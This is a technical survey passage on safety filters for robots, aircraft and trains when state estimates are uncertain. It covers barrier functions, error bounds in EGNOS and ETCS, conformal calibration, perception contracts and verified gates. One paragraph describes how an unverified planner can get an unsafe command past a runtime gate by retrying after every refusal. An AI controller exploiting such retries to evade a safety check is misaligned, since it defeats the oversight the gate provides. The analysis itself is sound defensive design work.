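The theorem has two thresholds for the estimation error. The true state stays in the original safe set if the error is below the first threshold, and in an inflated set, where h may be slightly negative, if the error is between the two. The filter doesn't need the size of the error to run, but the designers need an error bound to know which guarantee holds. The weaker guarantee may not be enough. In the wall example, a negative h means that the object can no longer stop in time, so the designers would have to define h for an imaginary wall in front of the real one.

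If commands are unlimited, every ordinary barrier function also works as a robust one, but this is not true when braking is limited. At the edge of the safe set, the object in the wall example needs full braking to keep h from falling, so no braking power is left for the reserve. The designers could create a reserve by assuming that only 80% of the braking power is available, which raises the required distance at speed 1.2 from 0.72 to 0.90.

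Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot in a corridor that extends one unit to each side of the centre line. The robot was set to follow a winding path that ran partly outside the corridor, and the errors always made its position look safer than it was. An ordinary filter let the robot leave the safe set at an error level of only 0.1. Robust filters with sufficiently large γ₁ and γ₂ kept it inside at 0.25. But with γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2 and an error level of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path.

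Larger values don't always make the filter more robust. They also make the command change more sharply with the state, so the same estimation error causes a larger command error. Beyond some point, both thresholds shrink. The paper recommends starting with small values and increasing them gradually.

### Requiring safety at every possible state

The most direct repair is to impose the barrier condition on every state s in the uncertainty set:

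L_f h(s) + L_g h(s)·u + α(h(s)) ≥ 0 for every s in U(x̂)

This protects the true state as long as it lies in the set. The set contains infinitely many states, so the computation is difficult. The duality-based method mentioned earlier turns the problem into a different optimisation problem that a computer can solve in each cycle.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, apply the same idea to neural networks that estimate the state from observations such as camera images. An attacker can sometimes change a network's output a great deal by altering its input only slightly. GUARDIAN limits the effect in two steps:

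1. While the system runs, a neural network verification tool takes the current observation and a limit on how much someone may have altered it. It computes guaranteed bounds on the state estimates that the network could produce within that limit.
2. A safety filter then adjusts the command using these bounds instead of a single estimate. The filter comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that works backward from the collision states to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable.

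The first step replaces a general assumption about the estimator's accuracy with a computation for the current observation. If the tool finds that manipulating the image could put the network's estimate anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3 m, the filter can prepare for 0.8 m. But verifying the network shows only how much its output can change when the input changes. If the network would misjudge the distance even in the unaltered image, the true distance may lie outside that range, so the guarantee also needs evidence that the network is accurate on unaltered images.

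### Building the estimator into the proof

The methods so far accept an estimate from any source. Designers who know how the estimator works can often predict how its error will change and reduce the margin as the error shrinks. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, Agrawal and Panagou showed that a controller can enforce safety together with an "input-to-state stable" observer. An observer is an estimator that runs a model of the plant and corrects it with measurements. Input-to-state stable means, roughly, that the observer's initial error fades until only an error in proportion to the disturbances is left. For observers whose error is only bounded, the result needs stricter assumptions about the plant. The proof covers only the estimator it was made for, so replacing the estimator means checking the assumptions again.

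*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* extends the idea to plants with limited actuators. The filter relies on a backup controller that can bring the plant into a small backup set and keep it there. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. It simulates the backup controller's recovery from x̂ for the next T seconds.
2. It surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The tube starts with the current error bound as its radius and usually widens with time.
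3. It requires the whole tube to lie in the safe set and to end in the backup set.

The estimates that meet the third requirement form a shrunken set. The paper proves that if the estimate is in this set, the backup controller can still bring the plant to safety from its true state. A filter that keeps the estimate in the shrunken set therefore keeps the true state safe. If the filter finds no suitable command, the backup controller takes over, and its commands always respect the actuator limits. This guarantee is the method's main advantage, because a barrier condition is useless if the brakes are too weak to satisfy it.

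The faster the tube widens, the more the filter restricts movement. In the paper's first simulation, an object had to stay within 2 units of a central point. The initial error was at most 0.2, and the filter looked 2 seconds ahead. The paper's formula for linear systems gives a final tube radius of 0.48. Its general formula, which also covers nonlinear systems, gives 1.48, which would leave the object little room to move.

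The true position stayed within its limits, though the simulated filter left out a term of the proved condition for simplicity. In a second simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation below a maximum speed. An ordinary backup filter that treated the estimate as exact let the rotation exceed this speed, but the new filter did not. The theorems assume that the plant moves exactly as modelled. The authors address disturbances in other papers, but those papers assume that the state is known perfectly.

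### Estimating only what the filter needs

A filter does not need every component of the state. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) considers a linear plant with linear safety limits. The barrier condition then has the form z + Du + b ≥ 0, where D and b are known and z is a single number that depends on the state. A functional observer estimates z directly, without first reconstructing the full state.

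Only an overestimate of z threatens safety, because it makes the situation look safer than it is. An underestimate just makes the filter more conservative. The filter therefore requires ẑ + Du + b ≥ ρ, where ρ bounds how far the estimate ẑ can exceed the true z. As long as this bound holds, the true state stays safe. In the wall example, a sensor that reads at most 0.1 too far but up to 0.5 too near would raise the required distance from 0.72 to only 0.82.

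Mousavi and colleagues simulated a mid-size aircraft whose sensors could not determine its full state. The aircraft had to keep its sideslip, the angle at which it moves sideways through the air, within 0.25°. Without a filter, the pilot's commands would have produced about 1.45° of sideslip. Two different filters kept the sideslip within the limit. In the first, z depended on the part of the state that the sensors could not detect, so the observer's error could shrink by a factor of at most about 4 per second. For the second, the researchers adjusted the barrier condition so that z no longer depended on that part, and the filter could calculate z directly from the current measurements.

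The method works only for linear systems so far. Its model contains no sensor noise or disturbances, so the observer's error and the margin ρ both shrink to zero. On a real aircraft, noise would keep the margin above zero.

### What the margins cost

All of these repairs make the permitted region smaller. With the position error of 0.3, the highest permitted speed at an estimated distance of 1 falls from 1.41 to 1.18. At an estimated distance of 0.3 it is zero, so the object can never get closer to the wall than 0.3 by its own estimate. This may not matter in an open hall, but a robot 60 cm wide has only 20 cm to spare on each side in a doorway one metre wide. If its sideways position may be wrong by 30 cm, a filter that allows for this error will never let it through, even when it is centred.

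The other drawback is that there may be no single command that is safe for every possible state. For example, suppose an aircraft flying toward a mast must pass it at a distance of at least 50 m and can move up to 60 m to either side before reaching it. Its estimated course passes 10 m to the left of the mast, with a possible error of 25 m, so the true course is between 35 m to the left and 15 m to the right.

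| True course | After a full left turn | After a full right turn |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m left of the mast | 95 m left, safe | 25 m right, too close |
| 10 m left of the mast | 70 m left, safe | 50 m right, just safe |
| 15 m right of the mast | 45 m left, too close | 75 m right, safe |

Neither turn is safe for every possible course, even though each course has a safe turn. The filter could have avoided this by acting a little earlier, while the aircraft could still move 65 m sideways. The two drawbacks are connected because the filter has to exclude in advance every situation that would leave it without a safe command.

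A ground robot has the advantage that it can stop. But if it is heading straight for a pillar and its state estimate doesn't show which side of the centre line it is on, a filter that requires safety for every possible state may keep it stopped there, safe but unable to reach its goal.

### A comparison on simulated and real robots

Rober, Jia and How (2026) propose a compromise for this case in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. Their drift-measurement-robust (DMR) filter takes the worst case over the uncertainty set for L_f h + α(h), the part of the condition that the command cannot influence. It uses only the estimate for L_g h, which determines the effect of steering. The filter can then choose a side, but it may choose the wrong one.

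After choosing a command, the computer can check whether the approximation was harmless. It calculates how much smaller L_g h·u could be at another state in the set and checks whether the condition has at least that much slack. If it does, the command is certified safe for the true state. A certified command satisfies the condition at every state in the set, so a filter that checks every state could have chosen it too. Any advantage the DMR filter has in getting past obstacles must therefore come from moments when its certificate does not hold.

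A second version, the neural measurement-robust (NMR) filter, replaces the worst-case calculation with a small neural network and has no formal guarantee. The network first learns to imitate the DMR filter, then uses simulated runs to learn where a smaller margin is enough.

The authors compared their filters with existing ones in simulations in which a vehicle had to fly or drive past an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm. Each filter had 1,000 runs at each error level, and the error stayed constant during a run. The comparison does not include the measurement-robust filter of Dean and colleagues. These are the results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables:

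| Filter | Collisions at error level 0.1 | Collisions at error level 0.3 | Average time to goal at 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 81.9% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust, γ₁ and γ₂ adjusted during the run | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
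| Every possible state (duality-based) | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

At the lower error level, even the ordinary filter almost always prevented a collision. At the higher level, a robust filter with small γ values was hardly better than the ordinary one. This is consistent with the robust filter's theorem, which guarantees only that the state stays in an inflated safe set once the error exceeds the first threshold.

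The duality-based filter's caution did little harm to the quadrotor's performance, although Rober and colleagues call the filter overly conservative. The quadrotor never collided, took about 0.1 seconds longer than with the DMR filter, and failed to reach the goal in 2% of runs at the higher error level and 3% at the lower one. The filter's computing time is a larger problem. It needed 45 ms per step on a desktop computer, while a controller that runs 100 times per second has only 10 ms.

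Hesitation was a bigger problem in simulations of a simpler vehicle moving in a plane, where the duality-based filter took much longer to get around the obstacle. GUARDIAN did worse. In some runs the vehicle collided, and in many it did not reach the goal within 20 seconds. GUARDIAN's theory covers only commands that consist of a single number, and this vehicle needs two, so the result does not reveal a flaw in its proof. The quadrotor test did not include GUARDIAN because its reachability computation is not feasible with 12 state variables.

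They also tested the NMR filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the authors added a sideways error of 15 cm. It collided in three of ten trials with an ordinary barrier filter and in none of ten with the NMR filter. Ten trials per filter are too few to estimate the difference reliably. The test also did not examine what happens when the error bound is wrong, because the authors had set the bound to cover both the added error and the growing drift, which they had measured in earlier runs.

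## Where does the error bound come from, and how far can it be trusted?

In the tests with the four-legged robot, Rober and colleagues could set the bound from errors they already knew. Manufacturers of aircraft, trains and cars have to justify a bound on future errors. The aviation and rail industries do this with error models, safety analysis and wide margins. Robotics researchers increasingly calculate bounds from recorded errors, which are often almost the only evidence available for cameras.

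### A bound for every satellite position

EGNOS is a European system that makes GPS accurate and trustworthy enough for aircraft to use on approach. Its ground stations receive the GPS signals and work out corrections, together with bounds on the errors that remain in the satellites' orbits, their clocks and the signal delay in the upper atmosphere. Geostationary satellites relay this information to aircraft. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) describes what a receiver does with it:

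1. It computes its position and two protection levels. The horizontal one is the radius of a circle that should contain the horizontal error, and the vertical one bounds the error in height.
2. It compares each protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that the current operation tolerates.
3. If a protection level exceeds its alert limit, the service counts as unavailable for that operation.

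The protection levels define an uncertainty set around the reported position, and the state premise is that the aircraft is inside it. A receiver cannot measure its own error, so step 3 compares two numbers computed on board.

Aviation calls an error hazardously misleading if it exceeds what the operation tolerates and lasts longer than the time allowed for a warning, the time to alert. The integrity risk is the probability that this happens. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets these limits:

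| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 s | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 s | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

In a Category I approach, an aircraft can descend to about 60 m above the runway before the pilots have to see it. The requirement permits two unannounced dangerous errors in ten million such approaches. It also permits a dangerous error that lasts less than six seconds. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s on a normal glide path descends about 22 m in that time, so a proof that requires the true state to be in the uncertainty set at every instant would need extra margin for the delay.

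Alert limits are much wider than typical errors. EGNOS has a specified vertical error of at most 4 m 95% of the time, so a designer who used 4 m as the bound would be wrong one time in twenty.

Engineers need an assumption about rare errors to get from 95% to one failure in ten million. The European Union document describes a protection level as a conservative estimate of an error that follows a bell curve. Such an error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million times. If one measurement in a thousand came from a curve three times as wide, the 95% figure would barely change, but errors beyond the old 5.33 standard deviations would become about 760 times as frequent. The estimate therefore has to be conservative, and ordinary accuracy data cannot confirm it.

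A single error that exceeded the protection level without a timely alert would count as an integrity event and cast doubt on the bound. During the solar and geomagnetic storms of October 2023, the protection levels grew and EGNOS became unavailable for some approaches in parts of Europe, as designed. The document reports no integrity event anywhere in the service area in connection with such disturbances. That is good evidence for the bound, but far from a direct test of the required integrity risk. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach would take about 15 million approaches without a failure, or 71 years for one receiver at 150 seconds per approach.

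EGNOS can bound only the errors that its ground stations can observe. Its promised performance assumes a receiver with no failure that affects integrity. Signals reflected from nearby buildings can shift the estimated position by tens of metres, and EGNOS cannot correct this error because it occurs only at the user's location. A bound that holds for an airliner therefore may not hold for a delivery robot in a city street.

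The document's list of limitations also includes jamming and spoofing, which it treats as a matter for local authorities. It says they are likely to reduce accuracy or cause a loss of service, but that in all the listed cases "the integrity is not compromised". That claim is hard to reconcile with the false positions that EASA describes. A receiver that accepts counterfeit signals also uses them to compute its protection levels, so nothing ensures that the aircraft is inside the circle.

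### Trains: an interval that grows until the next balise

Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train learns its exact position when it passes a balise, a transponder fixed between the rails. It then measures how far it has travelled from the balise, a process called odometry. *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), from the suppliers' consortium UNISIG, limits the error in a measured distance s to 5 m plus 5% of s. The permitted error in measured speed is ±2 km/h below 30 km/h, rising steadily to ±12 km/h at 500 km/h.

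A train that has measured 1,000 m since the last balise may therefore be anywhere between 945 and 1,055 m from it. To protect a danger point ahead, the onboard computer calculates braking from the foremost position in this interval. This rule is in the system requirements specification, SUBSET-026, which ERA, the EU's railway agency, lists as mandatory.

Suppose the danger point is 2,000 m beyond the balise and the odometry only just meets its accuracy requirement. The train must then stop when it has measured 1,900 m, because the possible error at that distance is 100 m. It may actually have travelled only 1,800 m, so it could stop 200 m short. A second balise 200 m before the danger point reduces this loss to less than 30 m. Railways can thus tighten the bound by installing more balises.

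The equipment also uses the rear end of the interval. If a train overruns certain limits, the equipment must order emergency braking within a second after the rearmost possible position of the train's front passes the limit. By then, every position in the interval is beyond the limit, so an odometry error alone cannot trigger the brake.

The 5% figure applies to equipment that is working properly. When wheels slide during braking, a sensor that counts their turns underestimates the distance travelled. UNISIG therefore also requires the equipment to compute a safe confidence interval even when it malfunctions. The specification does not cover how a supplier demonstrates this.

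A companion document, UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), lists a failure of the state premise as a hazardous event, in which the confidence interval "does not include the real position of the train". The onboard equipment as a whole must not cause a train to exceed its safe speed or distance more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or about once in 114,000 years for one train in constant service. Odometry has to share this allowance with the other onboard functions.

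No test programme can confirm such a rate, so suppliers have to argue for it by analysing how components fail and by following the strictest development process in the railway standards. Trains can, however, detect a wrong interval in operation. Trackside equipment sends the train the expected location of the next balise, and if the train finds the balise outside the expected stretch, either the interval or the recorded location is wrong. Unlike the filters in the accident cases, which compared readings only with each other or with an estimate, this check compares the estimate with a fixed physical point.

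People therefore also have to trust the recorded locations. If a balise lies 100 m from its recorded place, a train passing it will get a narrow interval that does not contain the train's true position. UNISIG states that safety depends crucially on the quality of the data ETCS receives from outside. Its numerical targets cover only random errors. It gives no rate for forged radio messages, because nobody can estimate how often attackers will strike, and relies instead on cryptography and the secrecy of the keys.

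Railways are now working on positioning that does not depend on the last balise. *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (Europe's Rail, 2025) describes a system that would give a confidence interval for a train's absolute position at any time, instead of one that grows between balises and resets at each one.

### Conformal prediction: a bound from recorded errors

Many robots have neither a published error model nor balises. If their developers can record the true state during tests, for example with cameras mounted around a laboratory, they can compute a bound from the errors they observe. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this without assuming the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

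Suppose a developer makes nine test runs and records the largest distance error in each. In order of size, the errors are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1 m. The developer wants a bound that holds in at least 80% of runs:

1. Add one to the number of runs, which gives 10.
2. Multiply by the desired probability, which gives 8, and round up if the result is not a whole number.
3. Take the eighth smallest error as the bound, here 1.2 m.

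If the next run is of the same kind as the first nine, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the largest errors from all ten runs are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds 1.2 m only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

Higher probabilities need more runs. With nine runs, the method can guarantee at most 90%, using the largest error, 2.1 m, as the bound. A 95% bound takes at least 19 runs. To meet the integrity risk requirement for a Category I approach, the method would need almost five million runs.

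The phrase "no different in kind" refers to an assumption called exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any recorded run would not change the probabilities. The runs don't have to be independent, and the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method uses only one number per run.

The 95% is also an average over all runs. If 5% of runs take place at dusk and the sensor fails in all of them, a 95% bound can be correct even though it never holds at dusk. The actual coverage also depends on which runs are in the calibration set. With 500 calibration runs and a 95% target, it will usually lie between 93% and 97%.

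### The 2026 result on barrier-value functions

*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* uses a conformal bound on the estimation error to prove a safety result about the true state. Conformal prediction bounds the error at regular sampling times, and an assumption about how fast the error can grow extends the bound to the time between samples. The safety filter then uses the smallest safety margin among all states within that bound of the estimate.

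The paper's safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen failure rate of the error bound. Theorem 2 adds no further probability of failure, because everything after the conformal step is a worst-case calculation. The theorem requires that the true state is safe and the estimate is certified at the start, and that the filter always applies a permitted command.

In the paper's simulation, a vehicle moved in a plane among round obstacles for 5 seconds. It measured its position to within 0.1 units in each direction and had to estimate its speed. The paper used 500 calibration runs to obtain a 95% radius of 0.0742 for the combined error in position and speed. The vehicle passed safely between obstacles in the run shown in the paper. The paper reports that the vehicle was safe in more than 95% of cases but gives no exact rate.

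The equations of this example also show how easily a calibrated bound can fail. The vehicle's acceleration may be disturbed by up to 0.1 in each direction, and the estimator does not use its position measurements to correct its speed estimate, so every disturbance feeds into the speed error. In the calibration runs, the disturbances were random and mostly cancelled out. A steady push of 0.1, like a constant wind, is within the stated limits, but its effect builds up until the speed error alone exceeds the radius after about 0.75 seconds. After 5 seconds, the speed estimate is off by 0.5 and the position estimate by about 0.22, a combined error more than seven times the radius.

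The growth assumption also fails in the paper's own example. The paper sets the fastest possible growth of the error at 0.0146 per second, but the disturbance alone can change the speed error at 0.1 per second. This matters little over the 0.02 seconds between samples, but the theorem requires the assumption to be true. Calibrating with steady winds as well as random gusts would have produced a much larger radius.

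### When the controller changes the data

Weather, wear and new surroundings can all make deployment differ from calibration. So can the controller, because it affects where the robot goes and what its sensors measure. For example, a safety filter with a wide margin keeps a robot in the middle of a corridor, where its distance sensor may work well. If developers calibrate there, get a small error bound and narrow the margin, the robot will move closer to the walls, where the errors may be larger.

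*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* deals with this loop by calibrating with the same controller and filter that will run later, and repeating the calibration until the radius stops changing. In its example, the repetition made no difference because the command affects the true and estimated states equally and so cancels out of the error. Repeating the calibration would usually matter with a camera or a laser scanner.

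*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that conformal-style certificates hold only for the behaviour of one particular closed loop. If the bound comes from runs with controller A, installing controller B requires a new calibration, even if the sensors, filter and fallback are unchanged. This is awkward for runtime assurance, which is meant to let engineers replace the unverified controller freely.

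A conformal bound is also harder to refute than a fixed one. One error of 3.5 m disproves a manufacturer's claim of ±3 m, but a 95% bound allows failures in up to one run in twenty. Twelve failures in 100 runs would be strong evidence against it, since that many would occur less than 1% of the time if the bound held. To count the failures, developers need to keep making test runs with reference measurements after the system enters service.

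### Contracts for learned perception

A camera's data sheet cannot provide a bound on the error of a position estimate, because the error depends on what is in the picture and on the neural network that interprets it. Proving a bound would require a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce from a given place, in every light and weather, and nobody has such a description for a real road.

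In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues (2022) start instead from the safety requirement and work out which estimates a controller could receive without causing harm. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois later called the result a perception contract, which specifies, for each true state, the set of estimates the perception system may return.

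With a 3 m margin, the gate on the car from the earlier examples permits acceleration at 20 m/s if the distance reading is above 39.01 m. Acceleration at that speed is safe if the true distance is above 36.01 m.

| True distance | Readings that the contract permits | Largest harmless overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 34.5 m | up to 39.01 m | 4.51 m |
| 36.0 m | up to 39.01 m | 3.01 m |
| 50.0 m | any | no limit |

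At 50 m, no reading can cause a collision in the next cycle, because both braking and accelerating are safe. Readings that are too low never cause a collision. So a contract can be much easier to meet than a uniform ±3 m bound, and it shows developers where accuracy matters.

Hsieh and colleagues then replace the neural network with the contract in the proof, and verify that the vehicle stays safe for every estimate the contract permits. They apply the method to a car that follows a lane and to a farm robot. To check the real network against the contract, they measure the share of sample images for which its estimate is permitted, and examine how this share changes with lighting, road surface and type of plant. They say that a formal link between the network and the contract is beyond current verification techniques.

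Later work refines the contract but does not remove the need for tests. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, give algorithms that learn a contract from a finite set of images. Li, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, study an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Their analysis can identify conditions, such as a low sun, in which the system might be unsafe. Operators can exclude those conditions, but a person or a monitoring system must then recognise them in time.

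Other researchers do prove statements about networks that receive images, and how far each proof can be trusted depends on which images it covers. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to produce runway images from an aircraft's position and heading. They joined it to the controller and proved that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway. The proof covers every image the second network can generate. A real image with an unusual shadow may not be among them, so the researchers also measured how well the generated images represent real ones.

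*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) relies on smoothness instead. If a camera system is accurate at the places where its developers tested it, and its error changes only gradually from place to place, it is also fairly accurate in between. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m at test points 40 cm apart along a line, and changes by at most 0.5 m per metre. No place between the test points is more than 20 cm from one of them, so the error is at most 0.2 m everywhere on the line. The argument holds only if the limit on the rate of change is correct. It also assumes that the image depends only on position, but new road markings or a wet surface can change the image without the camera moving.

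The amount of testing limits what any of these methods can show. If a network meets its contract on 3,000 randomly chosen images, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a network processing 30 images per second would break its contract every 33 seconds on average. Failures tend to come in clusters, because a shadow that causes an error in one image will still be there in the next. Failures are then rarer but last longer, and a gate handles a lasting error less well than a single bad reading.

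### Adding up the probabilities

Even if every individual bound is correct, designers can combine them wrongly. A common description of a drone's state uses thirteen numbers: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rotation rate. If each number has a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the probability that all thirteen intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so the true state is outside the combined set almost half the time.

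Real errors are rarely independent. The probability that all thirteen intervals hold can be as high as 95% if the errors all exceed their bounds at the same moments, and falls to 35% if no two ever do. The safe method is to divide the permitted 5% among the thirteen intervals, so that each must hold with 99.6% probability. For errors that follow a bell curve, this makes every interval about 50% wider. Designers can instead bound one combined error, as the barrier-value paper does, but they then have to decide how to weigh a metre of position against a metre per second of speed.

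The same problem arises over time. The simulation in that paper has 250 time steps. If an error bound held with 95% probability at each step and the errors were independent, it would hold throughout a run about three times in a million. If the error stayed constant during each run, the probability would be 95%. We can't tell from a guarantee for single steps which case applies, and this limits what we can conclude from Paudel and Borquez's result, which holds at each moment separately.

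One remedy is to add up the failure probabilities of all the steps, as *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* does for its gate. With this method, a bound that holds over 250 steps with 95% probability must hold at each step with 99.98% probability. The other remedy is to calibrate on the worst error of each complete run, as in the example with nine runs. This usually gives a tighter bound, but it covers only runs of the same length, so calibrating on 5-second runs gives no guarantee for a robot that works for an hour.

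Integrity risks also need to be converted to the same time period before they are compared. A drone that relied continuously on a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach would go through 24 periods of 150 seconds every hour. Its permitted risk would be 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 48 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a non-precision approach.

Repeated attempts can also weaken a guarantee. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* considers a gate that wrongly accepts an unsafe command with 5% probability, and a planner that keeps submitting new commands until one passes. If all the commands are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 40% within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. A planner can therefore get an unsafe command past the gate by retrying after every refusal, even if it wasn't designed to deceive the gate.

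## What joins the trusted computing base, and how can it be kept small?

A trusted computing base consists of all the components whose failure can break a guarantee undetected. The term comes from computer security, where the US Department of Defense used it in its 1980s criteria for evaluating computers to mean the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The rest of the computer can misbehave without breaking the policy. A component is "trusted" if the guarantee depends on it, even if the component is badly made. Designers keep the base small so that people can examine all of it.

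For a gated actuator, the size of the trusted computing base depends on the safety claim. If the claim is that every command is safe given the estimated state, the base contains the gate, the fallback controller, the computer that runs them and the software that checked the proof. The unverified controller is outside the base as long as it cannot bypass the gate or overwrite the gate's memory. The base must also include everything between the obstacle and the estimate stored in memory if the claim is about the true state.

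### From the obstacle to the number in memory

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s hit an obstacle because its distance reading was 3 m too long. Many components could cause such an error.

| Component | Example of an error that looks plausible |
|---|---|
| Transducer, the part that reacts to light or movement | A laser beam passes through a glass panel and measures the wall behind it |
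| Mounting and calibration | A radar turned 2° sideways places an obstacle 37 m away 1.3 m to the side |
| Analogue electronics | A drifting reference voltage stretches every reading by 3%, so 34 m becomes 35 m |
| Driver, the software that reads the device | The driver repeats the last value after the device stops answering |
| Data bus | A value arrives under the label of another quantity |
| Clock | A reading is 0.15 s older than its time stamp, which makes it 3 m too long at 20 m/s |
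| Fusion software | The software rejects the one correct sensor |
| Maps and terrain data | A landmark is not where the map puts it |
| Learned perception | A neural network does not report a trailer across the road |

A gate may rely on a component for some things but not others. For example, it can brake when the distance sensor stops sending data, so the guarantee requires the sensor to be accurate while it works but not to keep working. The integrity checks described earlier therefore reduce what each component has to get right, but they rarely remove a component from the trusted computing base.

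### VeriPhy: proofs down to the machine code

The software part of the base can be made very small. The ModelPlex monitors described earlier are formulas about real numbers, and as Platzer points out, a computer cannot execute them directly without error. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem with a chain of proofs from a model to machine code.

Their example is a robot that drives toward an obstacle at distance d. It can set its speed instantly, up to a maximum V, and decides again after at most ε seconds. It may drive only if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it stops. The chain has four links:

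1. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex turns the model into a gate with a fallback, plus a check on the plant's movement, and a proof shows that this program is safe too.
3. A pair of 32-bit integers that enclose the true value replaces each real number. A comparison can then come out as true, false or unknown, and the gate treats "unknown" as a refusal. The theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checks that this arithmetic never accepts anything the original formula would reject.
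4. CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, turns the program into machine code that provably behaves the same way.

This eliminates the untrusted controller, rounding errors and the compiler as things that could break the guarantee undetected. It also removes most of the need to trust KeYmaera X, because a separately verified program rechecks its proofs. For the robot, the recheck takes 6.5 seconds.

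Bohrer and colleagues list what remains:

- the cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code, and a manual translation of definitions between them,
- a handwritten program that reads in the proofs,
- the software that solves arithmetic problems within the proofs, and
- the assumption that the untrusted controller cannot write to the gate's memory.

They describe these as "the components that must be trusted". No sensor is among them, but the theorem about the finished machine code assumes that sensing is sound. The sensing function is specified to return the values that the proof takes as the ground truth about the world. Whoever installs the system has to write that function, usually as a call to the sensor's driver. Bohrer and colleagues also note that their proof treats sensing as exact, although the method could in principle handle uncertain readings. They state these conditions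 as assumptions about the environment. The project summary *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* says that "all bets are off" if a system does not match its model. For a claim about the robot's actual distance from the wall, the sensor, its driver, the clock and the motors also belong on the list.

The tests used a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s, which started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight toward it. When a deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle, the gate overrode it and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped for an approaching obstacle and followed one that moved away. This shows that the gate works on cheap hardware without needless interventions. The tests are weaker evidence about sensing, because the laser sensor could be wrong by up to 3 cm, which is more than the robot's final distance from the obstacle.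 Each control cycle took about 0.2 seconds, most of it spent communicating with that sensor through an unverified Python driver.

The check on the plant's movement would not catch the most dangerous sensor error, a distance reading that is too long. Bohrer and colleagues relaxed the check to avoid false alarms, so it requires only that the new distance be at least as long as the distance the robot could still cover before its next decision. A reading that is too long always passes. Suppose the robot is 5 cm from a wall at full speed, and the sensor misses the wall and returns 100 cm. The gate approves another 0.22-second cycle if the reading is at least 5.5 cm, so the robot keeps going and hits the wall. The paper reports an obstacle detection rate of about 94% for the sensor.

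### Voting among redundant sensors

Installing several sensors can reduce a system's dependence on any one of them. Xiang and colleagues give a formal test of whether this helps. In their definition, a system has robust safety against an attack on certain sensors if being safe when the sensors work guarantees that it is also safe when those sensors return arbitrary values. The definition covers faults as well as attacks, because the cause of the arbitrary values doesn't matter.

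This condition compares two versions of a program, and engineers can sometimes prove it without proving either version safe. They can do this by showing that for every run of the attacked version, the original has a run with the same physical values at the start and after each control cycle. If the attack affects only a short piece of code, and that piece always delivers the same result despite the attack, the rest of the program cannot behave differently.

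They apply this to an anti-lock braking system, which needs a wheel's speed to tell whether the wheel is about to lock. Earlier researchers had shown that a small electromagnet near the wheel can falsify this measurement. The protected design has three sensors. It uses sensor 1 if that sensor agrees with sensor 2 or sensor 3, and otherwise uses sensor 2. With one compromised sensor, this rule always returns the true speed. If sensor 1 is wrong, it agrees with neither of the others, so the system uses sensor 2. If sensor 2 or 3 is wrong, sensor 1 still agrees with the remaining one.

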